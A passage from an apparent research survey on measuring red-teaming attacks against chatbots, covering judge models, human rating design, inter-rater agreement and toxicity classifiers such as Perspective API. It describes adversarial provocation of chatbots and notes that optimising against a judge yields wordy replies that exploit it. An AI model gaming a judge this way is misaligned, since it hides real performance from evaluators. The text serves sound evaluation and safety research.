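Narrow questions tend to produce better agreement. In *NC-Bench* (2026), the judge picks a label from a short list, such as whether the chatbot repeated, paraphrased or answered something. Two judges agreed with a human annotator at kappas of 0.75 and 0.82 on 60 replies, rising to about 0.90 when only pass or fail counted. *ToolTurns* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.68 for whether an assistant completed its task, against 0.53 across five aspects of dialogue quality. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026), a judge chose the better of two replies or declared a tie, and one of the researchers made the same choice in 74 of 80 cases for quality and 75 of 80 for staying on topic. These last figures don't correct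 for chance, and one person's opinion is a weak standard. Still, a judge can probably answer "Does this message respond to the previous turn?" more reliably than "How relevant is this message, from 1 to 5?"

Coherence has long been difficult to score automatically. In *On the Benchmarking of LLMs for Open-Domain Dialogue Evaluation* (2024), the best judge reached a correlation of only 0.27 for coherence. King and Flanigan attribute their lower figure for coherence partly to the complexity of judging the logical flow of a whole dialogue.

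A judge that agrees well with people can also stop doing so once someone optimises for its score. Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026), in *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, trained a small model to predict what a person would say next, using scores from a judge that compared its replies with the real ones. These scores rose throughout training. But when human annotators chose between a model's reply and the real one, they never chose the replies of models trained this way. About half the time, they did choose the replies of a model trained directly to make real replies more probable. The judge had given higher scores to wordy, over-accommodating replies. An attacker program that selects messages by a judge's quality rating could exploit the judge in the same way, so the tester should measure quality with a different judge or with people.

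### The DSTC 12 track

The twelfth Dialog System Technology Challenge (DSTC 12), a 2025 research competition, tested automatic scores for quality and safety in two tasks (Mendonça, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *Overview of Dialog System Evaluation Track*). In the quality task, entrants predicted how people rated 120 conversations between students and six chatbots from late 2024. The ratings covered ten qualities, including relevance and non-repetition but not fluency or coherence. Entrants could use only open models with fewer than 13 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about the much larger judges available in 2026.

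The organisers' baseline, a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters and a simple prompt, had the best average correlation, at 0.168. The two competing teams reached 0.150 and 0.136.

Even these figures overstate how well the systems did. The organisers averaged absolute values in case an entrant had reversed a scale, so a negative correlation counted as much as a positive one. The baseline's correlations were negative for trust, skill and proactivity, and its average is about 0.12 with the signs restored. *Neural Models and Language Model Prompting for the Multidimensional Evaluation* (Elizabeth, Kasicka and colleagues, 2025) describes one team's entries, including a system with a correlation of −0.28 for relevance. Under this rule it beat the baseline's 0.23, even though it tended to give higher scores to conversations that people rated as less relevant.

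The same team trained a scorer directly on human ratings. For relevance, its scores had a correlation of 0.79 with human ratings on the conversations that the team held back for development, but −0.10 on the test set. For three other qualities, the correlation fell from at least 0.68 to 0.14 or less. Elizabeth and colleagues suspect overfitting and note that the rating scales changed between the two sets. The development ratings for all four qualities were nominally on a scale of 0 to 100, yet most were between 6 and 10. This suggests that the development data mixed two scales, in which case the scorer may have learned to tell which batch a conversation came from.

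Each conversation had only one human rating, which limits how well any automatic score could perform. The organisers found that every automatic score favoured the Mistral chatbot, which people ranked significantly lower. Averaging over many conversations can't remove an error that consistently raises or lowers one system's scores.

The safety task was to classify a chatbot's reply as safe or unsafe, with categories such as violent crime, self-harm and hate. The measure, ROC-AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe reply gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen safe one, so 0.5 is chance. The best team reached 0.965 on a multilingual set. On a set about cultural norms and local laws, the baseline did best, at 0.513, and both teams scored slightly below chance. The cultural set counted for no more than a single language in the overall average, so the winner still averaged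 0.905 despite this failure.

### Judging conversations that contain toxic language

DSTC 12 tested quality and safety on separate conversations, so it can't show whether a quality judge still works when a conversation turns abusive. None of the other studies above measures this either. A judge might give an insult a low coherence score because it is unpleasant, even if it follows from the previous turn.

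Macocco and colleagues came closest. They used prompts designed to draw out toxic text and had a judge model rate the results, but the judge's safety training often prevented it from scoring how well a text followed its prompt. Their kappa of 0.62 for fluency comes from the other half of their study, on harmless topics. The judge agreed well with people about whether a text was toxic, with a kappa of 0.86 on 200 texts, but this doesn't show how well it judges the fluency of toxic text.

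Some studies cover difficult conversations but don't focus on abuse. *Evaluating LLM-Simulated Conversations in Modeling Inconsistent and Uncollaborative Behaviors* (2026) compares a judge with five doctoral students on 54 conversation continuations, and reports correlations of 0.55 for consistency and 0.59 for collaborativeness. *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026) covers emotionally and ethically sensitive exchanges, and its judge agreed with people most on empathy and respectful tone. These results are mildly encouraging for scoring attacked conversations, which can also be uncooperative or emotional.

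Harmless conversations cannot show how well an automatic judge's toxicity scores track human ratings. *Open-Source Large Language Models as Multilingual Crowdworkers* (2025) could not compute a correlation for toxicity because its judge gave every conversation in the human-rated sample the same score, "not toxic at all". The human raters mostly agreed with that score.

A tester who uses a quality judge on attacked conversations should count the cases where it returns no score. If the judge refuses mainly when the language is most abusive, dropping those cases removes many of the successful attacks, and the average quality score mostly reflects the attacks that failed.

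## How should people rate the conversations?

Human raters can rate conversations that an automatic judge refuses to rate, but their ratings depend heavily on what the tester shows them and how the tester words the question.

### One message or the whole conversation

Raters can score fluency from a single message, but they need the earlier turns to score relevance and the whole conversation to score coherence. For a general quality such as how human a chatbot sounds, the tester can ask raters for a score after every reply or once at the end.

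Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022), in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, compared these options. Crowdworkers judged either single replies or complete conversations, and either rated one chatbot or chose between two. Choosing between two complete conversations is a method called ACUTE-Eval, which Xu and colleagues had used in 2020. The researchers compared one chatbot with three variants that they expected to be worse, and calculated how often each method favoured the expected winner. These are the results for the question of which chatbot the worker would prefer in a long conversation:

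| Expected winner and loser | Choose between two replies | Choose between two conversations | Rate each reply | Rate one conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long replies against short ones | 74% | 77% | 55% | 58% |
| Large model against small one | 49% | 56% | 59% | 60% |
| Trained on dialogue against not | 93% | 70% | 64% | 71% |

No method was best for every comparison. Choosing between replies easily identified the model without dialogue training as worse, as its replies often made little sense in context, but it could not separate the large model from the small one. The time workers needed to produce a statistically significant result followed roughly the same pattern, so the fastest method also depends on which chatbots are compared. The reply-level figures somewhat overstate how well those ratings separate chatbots, because the researchers left out early turns and picked the scoring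 rule that separated them best. A method that found no difference between the large and small models may also have been right.

Ratings of whole conversations appeared to depend more on later replies than on early ones. If so, an attack message on the third of ten turns might barely affect the coherence score, while the same message near the end could lower it a lot. A tester comparing two attacks should therefore place them at the same point in the conversation.

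### Scales, comparisons and lists of faults

Finch, Finch and Choi (2022), in *Don't Forget Your ABC's*, tested another option, in which raters check each reply for specific faults, such as irrelevance or self-contradiction. They collected 400 conversations, averaging 30 turns, with four chatbots and had people rate them by four methods. For each method, they counted how many of the six pairs of chatbots differed significantly.

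| Method | Median minutes per conversation | Pairs separated on grammar | Pairs separated on relevance | Pairs separated on consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale of 1 to 5 for each reply | 19.9 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Scale of 1 to 5 for the conversation | 2.8 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Choice between two conversations | 4.4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Ticking faults in each reply | 15.2 | 3 (hard to understand) | 2 (irrelevant) | 5 (contradicts itself) |

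Having raters tick self-contradictions was much more sensitive than asking them how consistent the chatbot was, and they agreed more about most of the specific faults than about scores on a scale. Ticking had no advantage for relevance. The comparison used the same number of conversations for every method, but raters could score seven whole conversations in the time they took to score one conversation reply by reply, so the quick scale might do as well if each method had the same amount of time.

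Choosing between conversations did worst here, although it did well in two of the three comparisons by Smith and colleagues. Length may be one reason, since Finch and colleagues' raters compared two 30-turn conversations, while Smith and colleagues' conversations had 12 messages each. Newer evidence is also mixed. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), experts judging paintings agreed more when comparing them than when scoring them, in 14 of 15 groups of ratings. But in *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), two people choosing the more satisfying of two dialogues agreed only 47% of the time, or 65% when ties were excluded. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026) found in a pilot that people struggled to rank two reasonable replies, so it settled on asking whether a reply was reasonable, yes or no.

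Comparisons are fairest when both messages follow the same conversation history. *HEART* (2026), a test of emotional support, compares replies this way, with 15 raters for each pair. A tester could do the same with two attack messages, but the result would show only which one reads better, and both might read badly. To count the conversations in which an attack both worked and fit in, the tester needs a pass or fail for each conversation. Narrow yes-or-no questions are probably the best way to get that verdict, and they also suit automatic judges.

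### How much the rater sees

Raters tend to be generous when they lack information. Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2024), in *Context Does Matter*, showed crowdworkers replies from 40 conversations about choosing a film, with none, some or all of the earlier turns. Workers who saw no history rated more replies as relevant. Agreement on relevance rose from a kappa of 0.53 with no history to 0.61 with some and 0.70 with all of it. Agreement on usefulness rose from 0.64 with no history to 0.68 with some, but fell to 0.56 with all of it, so more context does not always improve agreement.

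In the sourdough conversation, a rater who saw only the remark about boastful neighbours would have no reason to call it irrelevant. Relevance raters therefore need to see the whole conversation before the attack, but they should not see the chatbot's reply to it. A reply that discusses the neighbours could make the attack message seem more relevant than it was.

Raters should also not know which attack produced a conversation. *Persona-Guided* hid the identity of each system and randomised the order of the dialogues. *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework* (2024) recommends shuffling because the order of tasks can reveal which system is being rated. Shuffling can't fully disguise a nonsense attack, but it stops raters from learning that, say, every conversation in the second batch comes from the same source. Mixing in control conversations, which continue the same history without the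 attack message, keeps raters from assuming that every conversation contains an attack.

All the conditions should also run at the same time. Smith and colleagues found that ratings of a single chatbot depended strongly on the day, perhaps because different workers were online. If workers rate one attack on Monday and another on Thursday, the difference in ratings may only reflect who was working.

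### Separate raters for quality and toxicity

A rater who has just marked an insult as toxic may be reluctant to give the conversation a high coherence score, even if the insult follows logically from the previous turn. Psychologists call this a halo effect, in which an overall impression influences judgments of separate qualities.

Ito and Kashima (2024), in *Mitigating Cognitive Biases in Multi-Criteria Crowd Assessment*, looked for the halo effect in ratings of 50 restaurant reviews and 36 personal profiles. Workers rated either one quality per task, such as coherence or readability, or five together. Ratings varied less when workers gave all five at once, which suggests the effect was present. Separate tasks cost twice as much, at $0.02 for each quality against $0.05 for all five. In *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (2026), a panel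 scored ten software products on nine qualities, and scores on eight of the nine correlated with the total at 0.93 or higher. The paper attributes this to a halo effect, though good products may be good in many ways. It recommends separate sessions or separate panels.

Some evidence, however, favors asking about several qualities together. Smith and colleagues got similar answers when they asked about preference, humanness and interestingness in separate comparisons. When workers saw all three questions side by side, their ratings for interestingness differed more from the others. The researchers suspect that seeing the questions together helped workers tell the qualities apart.

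None of these studies involved abuse, so the size of any halo effect from an insult is unknown. I would still have different people rate quality and toxicity, because the possible error is serious. If raters give successful attacks lower coherence scores because the chatbot's reply was toxic, the evaluation will understate how well those attacks fit into the conversation. The workers in the 2022 study of inconspicuous attacks judged both quality and toxicity in the same conversations, so its coherence scores may have this problem. Fluency, relevance and coherence can probably share a questionnaire. The two groups of raters should judge the same conversations so that the tester can match their answers.

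### Measuring agreement

Fleiss' kappa corrects the share of matching ratings for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the share of pairs of ratings that match for each reply, averaged over all replies. Three raters make three pairs, so a two-to-one split counts as one third. To find chance agreement, the tester calculates the share of all ratings in each category, squares each share and adds the squares.

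Suppose two people rate 100 replies. They both call 2 toxic and 94 harmless, and they disagree on 4, so observed agreement is 0.96. Of the 200 ratings, 8 are "toxic", or 4%, so chance agreement is 0.04² + 0.96² = 0.9232. Kappa is (0.96 − 0.9232) ÷ (1 − 0.9232), or about 0.48. If they had instead both called 48 replies toxic and 48 harmless, and still disagreed on 4, kappa would be 0.92.

The lower figure reflects a real problem. At least one rater called 6 replies toxic, but both did so for only 2. The toxic-reply rate is therefore 2% if both must agree and 6% if one vote is enough, even though the raters agree on 96% of replies.

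Kappa is also unstable when toxicity is rare. If one rater changed a single vote, so that the pair agreed on 1 toxic reply and split on 5, kappa would fall from 0.48 to 0.26. Finch and colleagues had so few "antisocial" replies, meaning insulting, hateful or very vulgar ones, that their estimate of agreement on that label was very uncertain.

Raw agreement alone can mislead in the opposite direction. *MEDAL* (2025) reports that raters agreed more than 95% of the time on categories such as "unsafe", and describes these as more objective than "repetitive", where agreement was above 74%. But two people who each marked a random 2.5% of replies as unsafe would also agree 95% of the time. A tester should publish kappa along with the full counts, including how often raters disagreed.

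Raters can agree very little on conversational quality. In *A French OSCE Dialogue Dataset and Controllable Virtual Patient System*, Bonzi, Bourgeade and colleagues (2026) had pairs of people rate recorded and machine-written conversations between doctors and patients. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when raters give identical scores and around 0 or below when two scores for the same conversation are no closer than scores for different conversations. The correlation was 0.13 for naturalness, −0.13 for fluency and −0.04 for coherence.

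The study had only 12 dialogues, so figures this low could occur even if the true value were around 0.4. It shows the risk of small samples more than it shows that people can't judge coherence. *Personalization and Evaluation of Conversational Information Access* (2026), a larger study with three workers for each task, reported a still modest average alpha of 0.44 across several qualities of chatbot dialogue.

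### How many raters

Most studies use three to five raters per item, partly out of habit. Studying the effect of more raters requires many ratings of the same conversations. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 123 people judge the same 350 conversations, in which someone had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. They later removed 19 raters for poor work, such as rushing or giving every conversation the same label.

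Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) used these ratings in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* to simulate comparisons between two models, one slightly worse than the other. The design that needed the fewest total ratings to reveal the difference had 40 to 100 people rate each conversation. But for toxicity ratings of social media comments, a single rating per comment worked best on half of the measures they tried.

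Advice also conflicts on how many ratings each item needs. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) finds that, on a fixed budget, using fewer items with up to 100 ratings each can make results more reproducible. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) finds that rating every document once gives more stable rankings than rating half as many twice. These results may be compatible, since a second rating adds little information about how opinion is distributed, while a hundred ratings add a lot. A tester who only wants to rank attacks by fluency should probably spend the money on more conversations, but one who wants to know how people's opinions of a chatbot's replies differ needs many raters per item.

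However, researchers can't measure agreement between raters if each conversation is rated only once. Finch and colleagues had a second person rate a random 100 of their 400 conversations, which makes it possible to estimate agreement without rating every conversation twice.

The analysis must also account for the same people rating many conversations. Fifty ratings from one harsh rater are not 50 independent opinions. When Pandita and colleagues ignored this in one comparison, the p-value fell from 0.045 to 0.019, making the result look more certain than it was.

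### Instructions and training

Finch and colleagues trained raters on three invented conversations for each task. After each conversation, raters saw where and why their answers differed from the researchers'. The third conversation served as a test, and to rate antisocial replies, people had to make mistakes on fewer than two turns.

This is a good way to teach people the difference between relevance and coherence. It is more questionable for toxicity, because it can raise agreement by selecting people who share the researchers' view of what is offensive. Testers should at least publish the instructions and the test. *The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (2021) offers a standard form for recording how a study defined each quality and collected the ratings.

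### People who provoke should not grade themselves

In some tests the attackers are people, and how well they do depends on their instructions and experience. The best evidence comes from the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue collection, which contains 5,784 dialogues between chatbots and workers whom Xu and colleagues hired to provoke them. The workers marked each reply as safe or unsafe during the conversation, and three other people checked the labels afterwards.

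The researchers used logistic regression to estimate how several factors affected the odds of an unsafe reply. The odds rose by about 15% with each additional utterance in a conversation and by about 4% with each additional task a worker completed. Workers who went on to do many tasks were also more successful from the start, and the analysis accounted for this.

Xu and colleagues think the rise within a conversation happened because workers discovered that chatbot's weaknesses. But the workers' messages also became more offensive as the conversation went on, so the chatbots may have been responding to a more hostile history. Whatever the cause, a test is unfair if it gives one attack to experienced workers and another to beginners, or if it compares short conversations with long ones.

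Partway through, the researchers changed the instructions to favour open questions on sensitive subjects over profanity. This raised unsafe replies considerably by the workers' own marking (a coefficient of 0.70), but much less by the independent raters' (0.19). If 10% of replies had been unsafe before the change, these coefficients would imply a rise to about 18% by the workers' marking and 12% by the raters'.

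The workers may have been too eager to see success, since provoking the chatbot was their task. They may also have recognised subtle offence that outsiders missed, so the independent figure isn't necessarily correct. But attackers can't judge the result impartially, because they know what they were trying to achieve. Their marks are useful for finding conversations to examine, while the attack success rate should come from people who took no part.

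### When disagreement is not error

Independent raters also disagree, and not always out of carelessness. Aroyo and colleagues cite earlier work in which African American and LGBTQ raters differed significantly from others in what they called toxic. In their own data, raters in some racial and ethnic groups agreed with each other more than raters in other groups did, although the ranking of the groups depended on how agreement was measured.

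They also compared the crowd's majority vote with a safety expert's judgment. The two differed on 34% of the conversations. Only the expert called the conversation unsafe in 30% of cases, and only the crowd did in 4%. "Unsafe" here includes misinformation and political statements, so disagreement about toxicity alone might be smaller. Still, a tester who switched from the crowd to the expert would get a much higher unsafe rate from the same replies.

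The usual solution is a majority vote. It gives each reply a single label, which an attack success rate requires, and reduces the effect of careless mistakes. It also keeps one unusually strict rater from deciding the result.

But a majority vote treats a reply that three of five people find toxic the same as one that all five do, and it counts a reply that offends two of five as harmless. If those two belong to the group that the reply insults, the vote discards the most informed opinions. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their reliance on consensus could miss offence to minority groups.

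With few raters, the vote may not reflect what most people think. If 40% of people would find a reply toxic, a majority of three randomly chosen raters will still call it toxic 35% of the time.

Reporting the spread avoids these losses, but some disagreement is noise. When raters are inattentive, the spread of their votes is poor evidence of public opinion. Aroyo and colleagues say that more work is needed to distinguish noise from sincere differences.

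A majority vote is reasonable for the headline rate if the tester chooses the rule before seeing the results. The tester should also publish each rater's vote and, where raters consent, their relevant background. Readers can then see whether nearly all raters or only a slim majority found the replies behind a 20% success rate abusive.

### Care for people who read abuse

More raters give a better picture of opinion, but they also expose more people to each insult. Raters in the DICES study took a median of two minutes per conversation, so judging all 350 would take one person nearly 12 hours. The consent form warned raters that the conversations were adversarial.

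Finch and colleagues let workers leave at any time and tested the chatbots themselves before exposing anyone else to them. Their chatbots almost never became abusive, though, so a test designed to provoke abuse needs stronger precautions. Raters should be able to skip a conversation without losing pay, and the tester should limit how many each person reads in a day. People who rate only fluency or relevance don't need to see the toxic reply.

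## What counts as a toxic reply, and who decides?

Testers can spare people much of this reading by leaving most of the judging to toxicity classifiers. But a classifier's developers have already made many of the decisions about what counts as toxic, and a tester who doesn't know those decisions can easily misread the results.

### From a reply to a verdict

To build a classifier, developers collect comments, have people label each one as toxic or harmless, and adjust a language model until its output matches the labels as closely as possible. For a new reply, the model computes a number, z, which is higher the more the reply resembles the comments that people labelled toxic. A common formula then converts z into a score between 0 and 1:

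score = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−z))

A z of 0 gives a score of 0.5. A z of 1.6 gives 0.83, the score of the insult to the neighbours in the sourdough conversation.

Perspective API's developers normalised its scores on a set of texts of which half were toxic, as Hartmann and colleagues explain in their 2026 critique, so a score of 0.83 does not mean that a chatbot's reply has an 83% chance of being toxic. Suppose that 0.83 does mean 83% in a set that is half toxic. The odds that a reply is toxic are then 0.83 ÷ 0.17, or about 4.9 to 1. If only 2% of a chatbot's replies are toxic, harmless replies outnumber toxic ones by 49 to 1, and the odds fall to about 0.1 to 1, a chance of 9%. The scores can still rank replies, but their average is not a toxicity rate.

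OpenAI states in *Upgrading the moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* that it calibrated the scores from its free classifier, the moderation endpoint, to reflect how likely a text is to match a category. This calibration is an improvement, but a score calibrated on one mix of texts can still be wrong for another.

An attack counts as successful when the reply's score reaches a threshold, and moving that threshold can change the success rate a lot. Wan and colleagues had a language model rate the harmfulness of 1,040 replies from 1 to 5. The success rate was 4.6% when they counted every rating of 3 or more, but 1.3% when they counted only ratings of 5. A second judge, which used a scale of 0 to 10, gave between 5.6% and 6.2% at every threshold they tried, because most of its scores were near one end of the scale or the other. Testers can check whether the choice of threshold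 matters by computing the rate at several of them. According to Hartmann and colleagues, researchers often pick a threshold such as 0.7 and don't report it.

A classifier may also ignore part of the reply. Perspective API scores only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit that its documentation omits. This hardly matters for short comments, but chatbots now often write several paragraphs, and an insult in the third would not affect the score. The tester can split a long reply into pieces and keep the highest score, but longer replies then have more chances to cause a false alarm.

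Finally, the tester has to choose a category. OpenAI's endpoint has 13, of which harassment and hate come closest to toxicity. Others cover self-harm, sexual content and instructions for crimes. *Moderation*, the guide to the endpoint, defines the violence category as content that depicts death, violence or physical injury. The overall verdict is positive if any category applies, so a tester who relies on it could count a chatbot's account of a battle as a successful provocation.

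### Replies that depend on the message before them

Changing the threshold won't fix a judge that lacks the information it needs. Dinan and colleagues distinguish between a chatbot that produces harmful content itself, as Tay did, and one that agrees with a user's harmful content or otherwise responds badly to it. They call the second problem the yea-sayer effect and associate it with ELIZA, an early chatbot that reflected users' own words back to them. They also cite an estimate that between 5% and 30% of what users write to chatbots is abusive, which would give a chatbot many opportunities to agree with abuse.

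A more detailed taxonomy comes from Sun, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Safety of Conversational Models*. It covers replies that look safe alone but become unsafe in context, and has six categories. Three of them belong in a test of toxicity:

- offending the user, which includes sarcasm and cursing back
- agreeing with toxic statements
- expressing a biased opinion about a social group

Two others, ignoring a risk to the user's health and giving medical advice without the expertise, are dangerous but not toxic. The sixth is giving an opinion on a sensitive topic, which the researchers found too subjective to collect examples of. A tester who counted such opinions as toxic would have to include a chatbot's criticism of a politician.

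Sun and colleagues then gathered about 11,000 message-reply pairs in which every unsafe reply looked safe without the message. They tested Perspective API and Detoxify, an open-source classifier, on some of these pairs. They measured performance with the F1 score, which has a maximum of 1 and combines the share of flagged replies that are unsafe with the share of unsafe replies that the classifier flags.

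Given only the replies, Perspective API and Detoxify missed nearly all the unsafe ones, with F1 scores of 0.12 and 0.10, compared with 0.48 for random labels. When the researchers added the preceding message, the scores rose to 0.58 and 0.57, but the classifiers got worse at recognising safe replies. The researchers attribute the improvement to toxic content in the preceding messages. If so, the classifiers would also flag a kind and sensible answer to a hateful message. Wichers and colleagues found this error when they scored attack messages and replies together.

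A classifier that the researchers trained on such pairs did much better. Its average F1 across safe replies and five unsafe categories was 0.84 with the preceding message and 0.71 without it. For agreement with toxic statements, the scores were 0.95 and 0.81. However, the researchers labelled the agreement pairs with a program that recognises agreement, so their classifier may partly have learned to imitate that program, which makes this result less impressive. All the pairs also contain only one earlier message, so the results don't show whether a classifier would recognise an insult that depends on something the user said ten turns earlier.

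The choice of judge can also hide a chatbot's weakness. Of the three chatbots the researchers tested in 2021, BlenderBot was the safest overall, but at least one of the others agreed with toxic statements less often. The researchers suspect BlenderBot agreed more because it was trained to express empathy. A judge that received only the replies would have missed most of this agreement.

Classifiers also make the opposite error and flag replies that reject abuse. For *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent more than five million queries to five commercial moderation services, including Perspective API and OpenAI's. The services often relied on the names of social groups to predict hate speech. They flagged too much counter-speech, meaning replies that challenge hate, and missed hate that contained no slurs or group names.

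The table shows how these errors could affect four replies to the same hateful remark.

| What the chatbot does | Likely score for the reply alone | Verdict in context |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees in a few words | Low | Toxic |
| Repeats the remark in order to reject it | High | Not toxic |
| Insults the user in return | High | Toxic |
| Changes the subject | Low | Not toxic |

A classifier that receives only the reply would get the first two cases wrong. The judge therefore needs the conversation history and an instruction to assess only the reply. A tester can check whether this works by writing two replies to each of a few dozen hateful remarks, one that agrees with the remark and one that quotes and rejects it. If the judge often gives both replies the same verdict, it is unsuitable for this kind of test.

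### How Perspective API became the standard

For much of the field, one company, Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, decided what counts as toxic. Jigsaw launched Perspective API in 2017. The tool was free and fast, and at its peak it handled 500 million requests a day. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied it, 61 of which used it to evaluate language models. As recently as January 2026, *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* used it to score the toxicity of seven models' output, partly because of its established credibility in research.

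Jigsaw publicly defines a toxic comment as one that is rude or unreasonable and also likely to drive people away, but the people who labelled the training data were told they could call a comment toxic if it met either condition. The scores therefore measure something broader than the definition researchers quote.

Jigsaw also retrained the model without always telling users. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) measured the effect in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*. They used RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of about 100,000 text openings for testing whether language models continue them in a toxic way. Its creators had published Perspective scores for the openings in 2020. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored them in February 2023, about 10,000 openings changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way. The paper reports a net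 fall of 49% in the number of toxic openings, but the counts it gives fell from 21,744 to 11,676, which is 46%.

They also rescored the output of the 37 models in HELM, a public benchmark then about six months old. The main toxicity measure changed for only 13 models, but this caused 24 changes of rank. One OpenAI model moved from 35th place to 23rd when the share of its outputs counted as toxic fell from 10.7% to 9.0%. A small difference could move a model so far because many models had nearly the same rate. The least toxic models were hardly affected.

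This drift can make a useless defence look effective. When the outputs of one method for reducing toxicity were rescored only months after its publication, the average score of the worst output for each opening fell from 0.33 to 0.24, although the text had not changed. If a researcher scores a new defence today but copies the undefended chatbot's score from an older paper, the effect of retraining the classifier is counted as an effect of the defence. Pozzobon and colleagues advise rescoring all the texts in a comparison and publishing the date of scoring. For benchmarks that keep adding models, they recommend scoring a fixed set of control texts each time. If those scores change, the classifier has changed and the older results need rescoring.

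Errors that favour some groups over others are harder to correct. In an early evaluation, Jigsaw found that its Perspective API gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences in which people said they were gay. Later researchers found that it flagged African-American English and reclaimed slurs too often. It also rated German text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages, and scored an abusive Hindi word at 0.10 but the same insult in English at 0.97. Hartmann and colleagues point out that outsiders can measure these differences but not explain them, because Jigsaw did not document who labelled the data or how.

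In a test of provoked toxicity, this could make failed attacks look successful. An attack that merely steers the conversation towards gay people or Muslims could raise the toxicity scores of civil replies. The same chatbot could also seem safer in Hindi than in English only because the classifier recognises fewer Hindi insults.

Perspective API was not necessarily worse than its competitors. It detected hate speech in real-world data poorly, but better than academic models did. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that its faults are well known partly because Jigsaw published so much about it.

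### What can replace it

Perspective API closes on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* explains that advances in AI have reduced demand for a separate tool of this kind. Jigsaw stopped accepting access requests in February 2026. It offers no help with migration and names no successor. Staff at Discourse, which makes forum software, recommend that its users switch to general language models.

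After the shutdown, nobody will be able to repeat a measurement made with Perspective API. To limit the damage, Hartmann and colleagues scored 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets between May and August 2026 and published the scores with the date of each query. The archive includes RealToxicityPrompts and the message and reply pairs of Sun and colleagues. A tester can run a new classifier on the same texts and see where its scores differ from Perspective API's. But the archive can't supply a score for a reply that a chatbot writes in 2027 or recover the model versions that older papers used.

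Several tools can do parts of the job.

| Tool | What it offers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Detoxify | Open model for seven languages | Learned from Jigsaw's data and tends to flag swearing whatever the intent |
| OpenAI's moderation endpoint | Free service with 13 categories | OpenAI controls the categories and the model |
| Llama Guard and ShieldGemma | Open models that apply a written policy | Results depend on the policy that the tester writes |
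| Prompted judge | Any language model with instructions | Accuracy varies greatly from model to model |

Hartmann and colleagues criticise OpenAI's endpoint because the name "omni-moderation-latest" can refer to a different model from one month to the next. OpenAI warns that it plans to keep upgrading the model and that users who rely on the scores may have to recalibrate. However, its technical reference, *Moderations*, lists a version with the date 26 September 2024 in its name. Testers should use the dated version and name it in their reports, although they would lose access if OpenAI withdrew it.

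Testers can keep a copy of Llama Guard, from Meta, or ShieldGemma, from Google, so the model they use can't be retrained without their knowledge. They can also write their own policy, for instance that agreement with a hateful statement counts as toxic. This is an advantage over Perspective API, but it makes testers responsible for defining toxicity. Two papers that use Llama Guard may measure different things, so each should include the exact policy text.

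Prompted judges offer the same freedom, and the best of them are much more accurate than the older tools. *Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome* (2026) compared several judges on posts from communities devoted to otome games, a type of romance game. These are the F1 scores on its two sets of posts:

| Judge | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective API | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| OpenAI's moderation endpoint | 0.18 | 0.09 |
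| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| GPT-4o | 0.55 | 0.18 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 0.15 | 0.08 |

The smaller GPT-4o mini did far better than GPT-4o, which found only 10% of the toxic posts in the second set, so a tester can't assume that a larger or more expensive model is a better judge. The ranking is of little use because all of these models are now old and posts about games are not chatbot replies. Accuracy is also a poor way to choose a judge. Most posts in the first set were harmless, so OpenAI's endpoint judged 89% of the set correctly even though it found only 12% of the toxic posts.

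The researchers ran the prompted judges at a temperature of 1.0, which makes a model's output partly random, so the same text may get a different verdict on a second run. Wan and colleagues set the temperature to 0, which largely avoids this variation.

According to Hartmann and colleagues, no available classifier has both a fixed, citable version and a clear statement of what it measures and its limits. They want research organisations to build one together and define toxicity with the communities that abuse affects most. Their proposal has no secure funding yet. In the meantime, they recommend human labels where possible, or calibrated open models reported alongside them.

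### Eight judges and the same replies

Researchers often leave the definition to the tool. Of the 76 red-teaming papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, only 5 developed their own definition of harm and 23 gave none. Another 18 left it to whatever model did the judging. (Of the nine papers that measured text quality, seven used perplexity.)

To find out how much the judge matters, the researchers sent 520 harmful requests to two older models, Llama-2-7B-chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using an attack that adds a machine-generated string to each request. One researcher labelled all 1,040 replies, following written criteria and without seeing the verdicts of the eight automatic judges.

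| Judge | Success rate, Llama-2 | Success rate, Llama-3 | Kappa with human labels | Successes missed (of 48) | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 4.2% | 5.0% | – | – | – |
| Search for refusal phrases | 6.7% | 6.3% | 0.69 | 7 | 27 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 6.7% | 5.8% | 0.79 | 3 | 20 |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% | 0.65 | 21 | 6 |
| OpenAI's moderation endpoint | 3.5% | 7.7% | 0.21 | 35 | 45 |
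| GPT-4o, scale, no criteria | 4.6% | 4.6% | 0.65 | 16 | 16 |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, no criteria | 4.4% | 5.2% | 0.76 | 10 | 12 |
| GPT-4o, scale, with criteria | 6.3% | 6.2% | 0.71 | 7 | 24 |
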